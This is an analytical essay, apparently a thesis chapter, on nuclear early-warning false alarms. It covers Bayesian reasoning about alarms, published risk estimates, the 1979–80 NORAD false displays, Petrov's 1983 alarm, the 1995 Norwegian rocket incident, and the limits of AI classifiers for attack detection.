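The machine and the officer together can never catch more attacks than the machine does alone. The officer can reject false alarms, but how well depends on what the officer knows. The illustrative sensor's alarms are right 1% of the time. An officer who sees only the alarm and dismisses half of them on instinct halves both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. The remaining alarms are still right 1% of the time, and the system now misses half of all attacks. An officer with separate information, who accepts 95% of true alarms and 1% of false ones, raises the share of accepted alarms that are right to about 48% and lowers the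 hit rate only to 94%.

Seeing the machine's raw data helps the officer only if the machine used those data badly or its yes-or-no alarm didn't show how strong the evidence was. Otherwise the officer can at best repeat the machine's calculation. Useful extra information might be a notice of a scheduled space launch, a call to a radar site, or a judgment that no government would start a war in this way. A second screen fed by the same fusion program adds almost nothing. An officer who has only five seconds also adds almost nothing, because there is no time to consult anything else.

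Designers have reason to set the machine's alarm threshold low, because a person can discard a false alarm but can't recover an attack that the machine never reported. If the threshold is too low, though, the person gets more alarms than they can handle. Sorkin and Woods argued that designers should choose the threshold that makes the machine and person perform best together, since the best setting for the machine alone may be a poor one for the pair.

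A probability is often more useful to the officer than an alarm. Suppose the machine puts the odds at 100 to 1 against an attack, and the officer has independent information that is 1,000 times more likely if there is an attack than if there isn't. Multiplying the two gives odds of 10 to 1 in favour of an attack. With only an alarm, the officer would have to guess how strong the machine's evidence was, and people seem to do this poorly. Earlier research cited in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) suggests that they adjust too little to a machine's yes-or-no output.

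In newer systems, the program may already account for the political crisis when it calculates its probability. If the officer then counts the crisis again, their combined judgment will be more confident than the evidence warrants, so the officer has to know what went into the calculation.

### Estimates for nuclear warning

In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) applied this reasoning to US nuclear forces. They compared four policies, from launching on warning to launching only after impact. For each policy, they devised a way to calculate the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that a malfunction or damage would prevent any response. They described their treatment of how many forces would survive as "very crude", which is a serious limitation because the consequences of a miss depend largely on survival.

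In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) tried to estimate the danger of false alarms in a crisis. They used NORAD's records of false alarms and assumed that the superpowers would launch on warning. They concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey, which treated every conference to evaluate a possible threat as a false alarm and made retaliation automatic if a conference took too long to resolve. Marsh thought the rising number of conferences might simply reflect more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. In Marsh's own model, accidental war was "not very probable" under launch-under-attack and significantly more likely under launch-on-warning, which the thesis treats as separate policies.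 The dispute is mostly about what people do with an unresolved alarm, which alarm counts don't measure.

Blair's work centred on leaders' prior expectations. *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) models how warning affects stability, and its account of NORAD's procedures shows why expectations matter. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's statement that NORAD "in effect assigned equal weight" to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment, so a tense political situation and one false alarm could have produced one.

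Bayesian reasoning supports believing an alarm more readily in a crisis, but giving an intelligence warning the same weight as the illustrative sensor would mean that the warning multiplied the odds of an attack by about 10,000. Political intelligence is unlikely to be that good. NORAD also came to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack. If a sensor is out of action 1% of the time even when there is no attack, losing it can multiply the odds by at most 100.

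Russian procedures had a partial safeguard. Barrett and colleagues quote a study edited by Pavel Podvig, according to which Russia could declare a missile attack on radar data alone, but with somewhat stricter criteria and a longer tracking time. In effect, the crew would compensate for the missing sensor by raising the threshold and gathering more evidence from the radar. Blair later judged, in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, that better relations after the Cold War made both sides more inclined to discount warnings, but that the risk would "spike upwards" in a nuclear confrontation.

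Barrett and colleagues produced the most complete public estimate of the risk that one side launches on a false warning. They built a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must coincide for this to happen, and ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges. They assumed that each side requires a warning from two kinds of sensor in calm periods but only one in a crisis. For alarm rates they used NORAD's counts from 1977 to 1983, when 43 to 255 events a year led to a first-level conference.

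The mean estimate was a 2% chance per year that the United States or Russia would launch on a false warning. The median was 0.9%, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. Assuming that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times lowered the mean to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

Two of Barrett and colleagues' inputs are doubtful. The first is the probability that a leader would launch on a convincing false alarm in calm times. They had one case to estimate it from, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, after which Russia did not launch, and their formula gives an average probability of one third. The second is the same probability in a crisis. They had no cases for this and treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which averages one half. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values, which is plainly right given these inputs. The absence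 of a war caused by a false alarm over 37 years is a weak check, because it is statistical evidence only against best estimates above about 8% a year.

Their treatment of time is more useful. They assume that first-level alarms take an average of three and a half minutes to resolve, and that the chance of an alarm remaining unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/3.5). At that rate, 37% remain unresolved after three and a half minutes and 14% after seven. Their *Appendix and Supplement* puts the most likely US decision time in an ICBM attack at about 15 minutes if officers wait for both kinds of sensor and 20 if they don't. For a submarine missile, waiting for both leaves essentially no decision time. If both countries credibly kept their submarines far from each other's coasts, the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%.

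Other estimates look similar. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds* (2013) put the expected probability of nuclear war from any cause over the previous 66 years above 50%, or about 1% a year if the risk was constant. Martin Hellman also estimated roughly 1% a year for all causes. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) later assembled 14 scenarios and 60 historical incidents as a first step towards better figures. In *False Alarms, True Dangers*, Barrett writes that the US government appears to have no consistently used method for assessing the risk.

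### A hit rate nobody can measure

A hit rate is the number of attacks a detector reported divided by the number that occurred. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so the hit rate of an AI classifier that labels events as nuclear attacks is zero divided by zero. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier catches at least 99% of attacks, testers would need about 300 real attacks without a miss. They can measure the false-alarm rate because harmless launches happen every day, but showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless events without a false alarm.

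Test missiles have real plumes and follow real trajectories, so developers can use them to measure how often software detects a launch, recognises the missile type and predicts the point of impact. They cannot use these tests to measure the accuracy of the final judgment that a set of launches is an attack, because an enemy may add unknown forms of jamming, decoys and sabotage.

Simulation can fill some of that gap. Engineers know the physics of plumes and trajectories well enough to simulate attacks of any size, overload the software with hundreds of missiles, or replay known faults. But simulation can't show whether their assumptions about the enemy are right. A 99% hit rate on simulated attacks measures how often the classifier recognises the kinds of attack the simulator's designers imagined. If the same people's assumptions shaped the classifier, a wrong assumption could cause a shared-cause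 failure, in which the classifier misses a real attack and the test doesn't reveal the flaw.

A classifier trained only on simulated attacks and real harmless events may learn to tell simulations from reality. It would then score almost perfectly in tests but could be useless in a war. Simulating the harmless events as well reduces this risk.

The classifier's stated confidence also needs correcting. Suppose developers train it on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and it then reports a 99.99% probability of attack. Those are odds of about 10,000 to 1, but they hold only if half of all events are attacks. At a base rate of one in a million, the same evidence means a probability of about 1%. A crew that saw only the larger number might understandably believe it. If developers know the base rate, they can correct for it with one multiplication. But as *Bayesian Updating of the Probability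 of Nuclear Attack* points out, the evidence behind such probabilities may be so thin that the figures are "fuzzy".

In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) wrote that an opponent can craft data that make a neural network misidentify an object with high confidence, and that older rule-based programs often perform poorly in situations their designers didn't foresee. They judged machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. AI has improved greatly since then, and a more capable system may need fewer examples to recognise something new, but it would still have no measured hit rate.

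Missing data is a problem for human crews as well as machines, because the crews have never faced a real nuclear attack. But replacing fixed rules with a trained classifier makes the problem harder to manage, because engineers can read and debate a preset threshold but may be unable to say why a neural network scored an event as it did.

Regional air defence has the opposite shortage. Wars provide plenty of real missiles to measure the hit rate, but friendly and civilian aircraft that resemble attackers in the middle of a battle are rare, so there is the least data on the false-alarm rate that matters most there.

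## The false attack displays at NORAD in 1979 and 1980

On four days between November 1979 and June 1980, screens at American command posts showed Soviet missile attacks although no satellite or radar had detected one. Each time, the error arose in the computers and communication equipment between the sensors and the crews. A single fault there can defeat a rule that two kinds of sensor must agree.

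### Two routes from the sensors to the screen

Four command posts assessed missile warnings: NORAD, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland. According to a report by two senators, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the infrared satellites sent their data straight to all four posts, as did the Pave Paws radars, which looked for submarine-launched missiles. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and sent the results to the other three posts.

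NORAD also sent out its own analysis of the satellite and Pave Paws data. For a submarine attack, an officer in Nebraska could therefore compare two displays, one fed by the sensors and one by NORAD's computers.

Those computers, known as the 427M system, were still under development while crews relied on them. According to the US General Accounting Office report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. It was about five years late.

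When data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts conferred by telephone. Hart and Goldwater list three kinds of conference and report how often each took place.

| Conference | Who took part and why | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers, to deal with harmless events or changes to sensors | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers, to judge whether a detection threatened North America | 78 | 69 |
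| Threat assessment | More senior officers, to determine the threat and begin protecting forces | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 | 0 |

Duty officers held about seven missile display conferences a day over those 18 months. All the routine ones followed either a physical event that a sensor had detected or a change in a sensor's settings. NORAD kept no records of false data from its own equipment before June 1980, but its spokesmen thought such data appeared two or three times a year.

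Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Odom (1979) reported to the White House that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, that the radar data indicated "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile heading for the sea off Oregon. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) says that the predicted impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

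The other two conferences, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, were responses to false warnings of missile attack. GAO lists a fifth, on 6 June, but the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that afternoon, states that officers handled the alarm without convening a conference at that level.

### A simulated attack on live screens

PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that the November alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., and the National Security Archive reports that 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens. The fullest early account is a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's crew could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and the duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

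Ten American and Canadian fighters took off, as did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war. Neither the president nor the defense secretary was aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown gave his account much sooner after the event, though he had an interest in reassuring the president.

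Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute, and the conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives a figure of eight minutes, which may be the time NORAD took to issue its formal assessment, and reports that the test data flowed for three minutes.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), engineers were testing the 427M computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display. It describes newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape as a distortion. Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, says the testers had planned to use an off-line backup but ran the scenario on the operational system. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that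 months of testing had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

Senator Gary Hart asked why NORAD had allowed development tests on those computers. NORAD officers replied that they had asked for a separate test computer but could not get the money.

Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Less than four months later, test data entered the live system as real on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, a computer at a new Pave Paws radar classed a simulated target as real. On 6 March, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position. Neither mistake caused a military reaction. For the second test, the organisers had notified every user 72 hours ahead and kept a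 telephone line open throughout.

### Two alerts in four days

The next serious alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. The timeline below combines Hart and Goldwater's account with the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles, then more after 18 seconds, and soon 200 |
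| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles and, shortly afterwards, 220 ICBMs that have all landed already |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC officers telephoned NORAD soon after the first display and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch. SAC's screen then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft. A few minutes later the false numbers returned. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the emergency command aircraft near Washington taxied into position for take-off, and the Pentagon's watch officer told its crew to hold there. The New York Times reported that missile crews had also gone on higher alert.

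By the time the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater explain that the officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But Pacific Command's procedures treated such a conference as a reason to launch its airborne command post. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

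Robert Gates, later a defense secretary, wrote that a telephone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning with news of 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200, and a third reported a false alarm a minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president. The National Security Archive placed the story in November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date is probably correct. The hour fits it much better, and the figure of 2,200 does too, because the June fault changed zeros into twos.

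NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. Programmers had installed a trap to catch any repeat, but when the error recurred at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, the trap did not stop the false data. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, and bomber crews started their engines again. This time the response was smaller. A missile display conference began within two minutes, NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the emergency command aircraft did not move. SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

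Earlier, on 28 May, SAC's screen had falsely shown 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act.

The Pentagon told reporters that each June alert lasted three minutes before other information showed it to be false, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'*. Those three minutes don't include most of the time crews spent on alert.

### How zeros became missiles

NORAD sent messages to the other command posts continuously so that they would notice if a line failed. When it had nothing to report, it sent a filler message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles.

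A small computer called a multiplexer put these messages together after the main computers had analysed the sensor data. A 46-cent chip in the multiplexer began replacing some of the zeros with twos. A count of 000 could become 002 or 200, which turned a line check into a warning of attack. In the common binary codes for digits, 0 and 2 differ by only one bit, so a very small electrical fault was enough to cause the error. The chip changed different digits in the messages to different command posts, more or less at random.

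The crew at NORAD was the best qualified to spot the error but could not see it, because NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed a false missile. The Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980) explains that the crew could not see the messages it was sending and assumed that other posts saw the same thing it did.

The software should have caught the altered digits, but parts of the system removed the error checks from messages and added them back later. A check calculated after the digits have changed will match the wrong number, so it won't detect the error.

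Engineers later added a stronger test, the cyclic redundancy check. The sender treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number (using arithmetic without carrying) and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainders differ. With a 16-bit remainder, the check detects every burst of errors up to 16 bits long and all but about one in 65,000 longer bursts. It works only if the remainder stays attached to the message from the original sender to the final receiver.

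### Why the crews did not believe the screens

Air force personnel interviewed by Hart and Goldwater gave three reasons for rejecting the false data in June 1980: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. According to the Department of Defense, sensor reports and computer output appeared on the same display boards, so officers could see the mismatch from the start.

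The false attack in November 1979 was harder to recognise. Its designers had meant it to resemble a real one, and it appeared at SAC and the Pentagon at the same time, so comparing the main screens would have made the warning look more credible. The direct sensor data showed that the attack was false, because the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on NORAD's display.

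Staff also checked with the radar sites, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. This was ordinary practice; Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes NORAD's director contacting sensor sites around the world as soon as a launch report arrived.

The Union of Concerned Scientists also credits low tension between Washington and Moscow with making officers sceptical in November. Political context probably helped, but it can't have been decisive. By June 1980 the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and relations were far worse, yet the crews still rejected the warnings within minutes. Neither Brown nor the senators list politics among the reasons. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, suggests that officers might have been more nervous and launched the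 bombers if a real Soviet missile test or a serious crisis had coincided with the false data.

Official judgments of the danger differ. Hart and Goldwater said the June alerts had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because only senior leaders could order an attack. GAO told Congress in 1985 that US forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, since starting bomber engines in response to a false alarm is a premature reaction but falls far short of launching missiles. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter after the November alarm that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger".

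The senators noticed "an air of confusion" among the command posts even after everyone agreed that the June data were false. They asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that arrived during that confusion.

### Whether the repairs would work on a fused display

NORAD moved software testing to a separate site that cost $16 million. It gave the filler messages that checked its communication lines their own format, so a corrupted one could no longer look like a warning. It also installed a screen and alarms that alerted its crew to every warning NORAD sent out. NORAD used a backup computer with different hardware and software while engineers added the new error checks.

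SAC also changed its rules. Its duty officer had previously alerted the bombers at any indication of attack. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) summarizes the new procedure, under which SAC would wait until either NORAD expressed medium or high confidence or the data sent directly from the sensors showed an attack.

If a modern command post sees only fused tracks and the fusion software creates a false one, perhaps because test data has leaked in, the cyclic redundancy check would not catch the error, since it shows only that a message arrived as sent. NORAD's monitoring screen would not help much either. In 1980 it would have revealed a difference between what the computers had calculated and what the multiplexer sent, but a false track created by the fusion software would appear in both.

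The separate test site would lower the risk of a leak but not remove it, because the errors of March 1980 began at a radar and a satellite ground station, outside the main computers. The separate format for filler messages would still be worth having, but it would solve a different problem.

The remaining checks depend on raw sensor reports. An officer who can see that no satellite has detected a launch can reject the track, whatever went wrong in the software. If the display shows only the track, the officer has to telephone a sensor site, and the call is useful only if someone there can still read the sensor's own output. Taking raw reports off the display would remove the safeguard that worked in all these incidents.

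Making every command post's display identical has a similar drawback, because differences between the displays helped to show that the data were false in June 1980. According to The IT Law Wiki's summary of a 1986 GAO report, the four main command centres still did not process and display warning data in the same way. The auditors had good reason to point this out, since officers who see different pictures may waste time arguing about them.

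A fused display could keep the safeguard by showing, beside each track, which sensors had reported the object and when. That list would have to reach the screen without passing through the fusion program, because the program could fill it with false reports too.

Even with such a list, checking takes time. The six minutes that officers needed in November 1979 would use up most or all of the time before a president's deadline if a submarine fired from near the US coast. The lack of radar detections was a strong reason to dismiss the attack in 1979, but it would be weaker evidence if the reported weapon were a long-range glider, which radars would normally detect only in its last few minutes of flight.

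## The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

The alarms of 1983 and 1995 came from mistakes about what the sensors had detected, whereas in the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 the satellites and radars had detected nothing. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite picked up bright infrared light over the United States that was almost certainly reflected sunlight. In January 1995 a Russian radar accurately tracked a large rocket, which was carrying scientific instruments.

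### Sunlight over Montana

The Soviet Union's first warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), formally entered service in December 1982. Ground radars could give Soviet leaders at most about 15 minutes to respond to an ICBM attack, because the warheads first had to rise above the horizon. The satellites were supposed to extend that to perhaps 30 minutes by detecting launches. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that the system went into service before it was fully ready.

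Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed how the Soviet Oko satellites watched the American missile fields. American warning satellites look down on the Earth from above the equator. An Oko satellite climbed to about 32,000 km over northern Europe and looked across the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Sunlight reflected from clouds would have to cross a long stretch of the lower atmosphere, where water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb the wavelengths the sensors probably used. The same air also hid a missile until it had climbed at least 10 km, which delayed detection by about a minute.

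Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, just after the autumn equinox, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the highest point of its orbit, in line with Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun beyond it. Forden and colleagues guess that high clouds over Malmstrom, above most of the air that would have absorbed the light, acted as mirrors at that angle and reflected many times more light than usual. This fits a Soviet commission's reported finding, summarised by Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting.

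Computers on the ground interpreted the light as one missile launch, then as several. Most accounts give a total of five, but The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* describes one launch and then five more within five minutes, for a total of six. In an interview in Graphic Online's *The man who may have saved the world*, the duty officer recalled that the alerts changed from "launch" to "missile strike" as the count rose, and that the system gave its warning the highest reliability rating.

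### What the crew could check

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in command at Serpukhov-15, the centre south of Moscow that operated the satellites. His main job was deputy head of the department that wrote the system's detection algorithms, so he probably knew its weaknesses better than most duty officers.

According to Podvig, the crew found no malfunction in the equipment or the software. They also looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* may describe the same check. It says that a group of "satellite radar operators", who were only a support service, told Petrov they had registered no missiles. The picture came from the same satellite as the alarm, so it was not an independent source. The crew could have used it to tell that the software had misread an image, but not to identify a reflection that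 also looked like a missile to people.

The ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. Physics Today mentions that they showed nothing unusual, but for roughly the first 15 minutes they would have shown nothing even if missiles were coming. Petrov had to report well before that period ended. He told the Sun Journal that the 15 minutes after his report were terrifying. By the end of that wait, the radars should have detected any real warheads.

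Petrov gave several reasons for calling the alarm false. The system was new and he doubted its reliability. A surprise attack seemed unlikely to him, even though relations with Washington "couldn't have been any worse". His main reason was the small number of missiles, because his training had led him to expect hundreds. PBS quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles".

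The small number of missiles detected was good evidence of a false alarm. Suppose half of all sunlight alarms would show about five missiles, but only one real attack in a hundred would. The count alone would then cut the odds of an attack by a factor of fifty. But the same reasoning would have misled Petrov if more clouds had caught the sun. Geoffrey Forden, who wrote the PBS account, thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles if the glint had produced hundreds of detections. Reasoning from the count also gives no protection against a real attack that starts small, such as a few missiles aimed at command centres. Petrov reported a false alarm in a firm voice, but told the Sun Journal that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure.

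### Why "flash" might be safer than "launch"

The satellite had measured bright spots of infrared light. The software interpreted them as a "launch", and the term "missile strike" added a claim about what the Americans were doing. A display reading "five flashes near Malmstrom" would have prompted the crew to ask what could cause flashes there, and sunlight would have been an obvious candidate. Because "launch" already gave a cause, the crew had less reason to look for another.

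The display could also have shown whether the spots were moving and how close the sun was to the satellite's line of sight. American satellites already used movement to tell missiles, which accelerate, from clouds, which hardly move in ten seconds. Their sensors swept the Earth every ten seconds, with each pixel covering a square about a kilometre across, and the system discarded most lights that were still in the same square on the next sweep.

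But if the software reported only flashes, crews would have to work out what each one meant, and in a real attack that would take minutes they didn't have. They might also stop paying attention if every bright cloud produced a report. I would therefore keep the software's classification on the screen, but label it as a classification and put the measurements next to it. Operator terminals photographed years later at Russia's eastern satellite centre offer some of this. They distinguish a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch, and have separate indicators that probably warn of interference.

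In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Podvig points out that American officers gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers even though the sensors showed no attack. He worries that an assessment from a sophisticated AI program might be even harder to dismiss. Telephoning a higher command centre would not settle the matter if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion.

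### The different versions of Petrov's story

Accounts disagree about what Petrov did with the alarm. PBS and Kimball say he refused to pass it to his superiors, and BBC's *Stanislav Petrov, who averted possible nuclear war, dies at 77* also states that he did not report it. The Sun Journal says he telephoned his superiors and told them it was false. Podvig agrees that Petrov reported a false alarm, but adds that the computers had apparently already sent the warning up the chain of command to the General Staff. Forden and colleagues had raised that possibility in 2000, because Petrov's later account suggested that the General Staff was calling him for more information.

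If the transmission was automatic, Petrov could not have kept the alarm from Moscow and could only have told his superiors whether to believe it. "Refusing to pass on the alert" may be a loose way of saying that he declined to confirm it, which would reconcile most of the accounts.

Almost no documents exist to settle the question. The story depends on memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews that Petrov gave years later, and one Russian history even places the alarm in July. Petrov also had a personal stake in the story, since he believed the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat for faulty equipment. His main reason for judging the alarm false, the small number of missiles, stays the same across his interviews. That consistency is reassuring, but it doesn't independently confirm his account, since every interview is with Petrov himself.

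The Soviet Union apparently responded to the alarm by assigning a satellite in a different orbit, over the eastern Atlantic, to watch the same missile fields. The sun could not produce mirror-like reflections towards both satellites at once, so one could check the other. This cost less than adding a second type of sensor, but it protected only against errors that depended on the viewing angle.

### A research rocket that resembled a Trident

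On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from the island of Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It had four stages and weighed about six tons. The Los Angeles Times article *‘Missile Attack’ on Russia Was Just a Science Probe* (1995) reported that it was the largest of the 607 research rockets launched from the site. The rocket climbed to almost 1,500 km, stayed at least 185 miles from the Russian border, and came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

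A Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula detected it. Forden and colleagues compared its flight with that of a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile, and found a series of coincidences:

- The first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect.
- The third stage burned out below the radar's horizon and then coasted into view. It trailed the rest of the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would.
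- The fourth stage reached a height and speed similar to those of a Trident during its second-stage burn.
- The nose cone came off at about the height and speed at which a Trident sheds its own.

They consider it nearly certain that the radar's computers were programmed to raise an alarm at this pattern.

The rocket could have been part of an attack even though it was flying away from Russia. Its path crossed the route that ICBMs would take from the main American missile fields to Moscow, and a Trident missile could have exploded several warheads high above that route to blind the radars before a larger attack. The radar had measured the rocket's position and speed correctly, but the measurements were consistent with both a scientific flight and the start of a nuclear war.

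Russia's leaders had good reason to choose the harmless explanation, because their satellites monitored the American ICBM fields and would have detected a mass launch within minutes. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged the system capable of detecting a massive attack, so the lack of a satellite alert was evidence against a mass ICBM launch. However, the satellites could not reliably rule out Trident launches from the Atlantic or Pacific. A Trident fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after radar detection. Forden and colleagues think this gap may explain reports that Russian leaders followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

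### The notice that did not reach the radar crew

Norway had announced the launch. Its foreign ministry wrote to embassies in Oslo on 21 December 1994, although a Norwegian defence spokesman gave the date as 14 December. Higgins reports in *How Boris saved the Kremlin* that Norway also sent a notice through the international aviation network and broadcast the details to ships on the day of the launch. A Russian scientist was visiting the range.

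Podvig thinks the alarm most likely happened because the radar's operators, and perhaps their command centre, never received the notice. It is less clear where the notice went missing. In The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*, a Russian Foreign Ministry official insisted that the ministry had passed it to the Defence Ministry on 28 and 30 December. The official was defending the Foreign Ministry against blame, but the Defence Ministry would not comment.

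The notice might not have prevented the alarm even if it had arrived. It covered three rockets that could launch on any day between 15 January and 10 February, and described where the stages would fall so that ships could keep clear. It identified the Black Brant XII and its four stages, but did not include its peak height, its flight path or a warning that it was much larger than earlier rockets. An officer who had seen hundreds of small rockets launched from Andøya could have read the notice and still not expected one that looked like a Trident.

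A more useful notice would let a radar crew compare the predicted flight with their own track minute by minute. The crew would not have to trust the sender completely, because any departure from the announced path would give them reason to raise the alarm again. This makes notification easier to accept than sharing warning data. The United States proposed a joint data centre in Moscow after 1995, but Forden doubted that Russia would believe American reports that no attack was under way. American officials admitted to him that, in 1995, such a centre would only have helped to deliver the launch notice. That would have been a considerable benefit, because delivery had failed.

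Norway changed its notification procedures after the 1995 incident. In January 1999, Russian sensors detected another Norwegian research rocket, and the missile forces treated it as routine, according to Jamestown Foundation's *NORWEGIAN MISSILE LAUNCH A “ROUTINE” EVENT THIS TIME*. Better notice probably helped, but the crews' memory of 1995 would have helped too.

Officers cannot assume that everything launched from Andøya is harmless. The Norwegian air-navigation operator's notice *Temporary danger areas established in connection with rocket launch from Andoya Space* (2025) announced two NASA research rockets for November of that year. Six months later, *Temporary danger areas established in connection with weapons testing from Andoya Space* (2026) announced military weapons exercises at the same site.

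### Whether Yeltsin opened the suitcase

President Boris Yeltsin told journalists the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase" for the first time. The suitcase holds a terminal, called Cheget, through which the president can confer with commanders and authorise the first step towards a launch. Forden and two colleagues, including Podvig, accepted in 2000 that Yeltsin had been directly involved, but by 2025 Podvig had concluded that the terminals were probably never activated. No disinterested and knowledgeable source had confirmed Yeltsin's story, and there was some evidence that aides had demonstrated the terminal to him the day after the rocket launch.

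Yeltsin had a motive to exaggerate. The Russian army was struggling in Chechnya, and he presented the episode as an answer to talk of a "weak army". Higgins reported at the time that some Western military observers in Moscow suspected Yeltsin of inventing the whole story. However, Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) quotes a former Russian diplomat as saying that the alert did reach the president's briefcase, though officials quickly realised the mistake. Podvig's version seems more likely, but the evidence on both sides is second-hand.

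The public panic came later and was caused by a news report. At 4.15 that afternoon, more than six hours after the rocket had landed, a military source told the news agency Interfax that Russia had shot down an intruding missile. The dollar rose against the German mark before Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later. Because the market was reacting to that story, its movement is not evidence of how seriously the warning crews took the radar track.

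### How close either alarm came to a launch

A former CIA official called the 1995 incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Forden wrote for PBS that Russia was poised, for at least a few moments, to launch a full-scale attack. There is little evidence for this, and Forden's own account makes it less plausible, because he was fairly confident that Yeltsin's display would have shown no massive attack.

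Podvig's main objection is that a warning could not by itself have led to a launch. He describes the Soviet procedure as a series of steps:

1. The warning system raises an alarm, and command centres assess it.
2. The General Staff's duty officer sets up a conference call with the political and military leaders.
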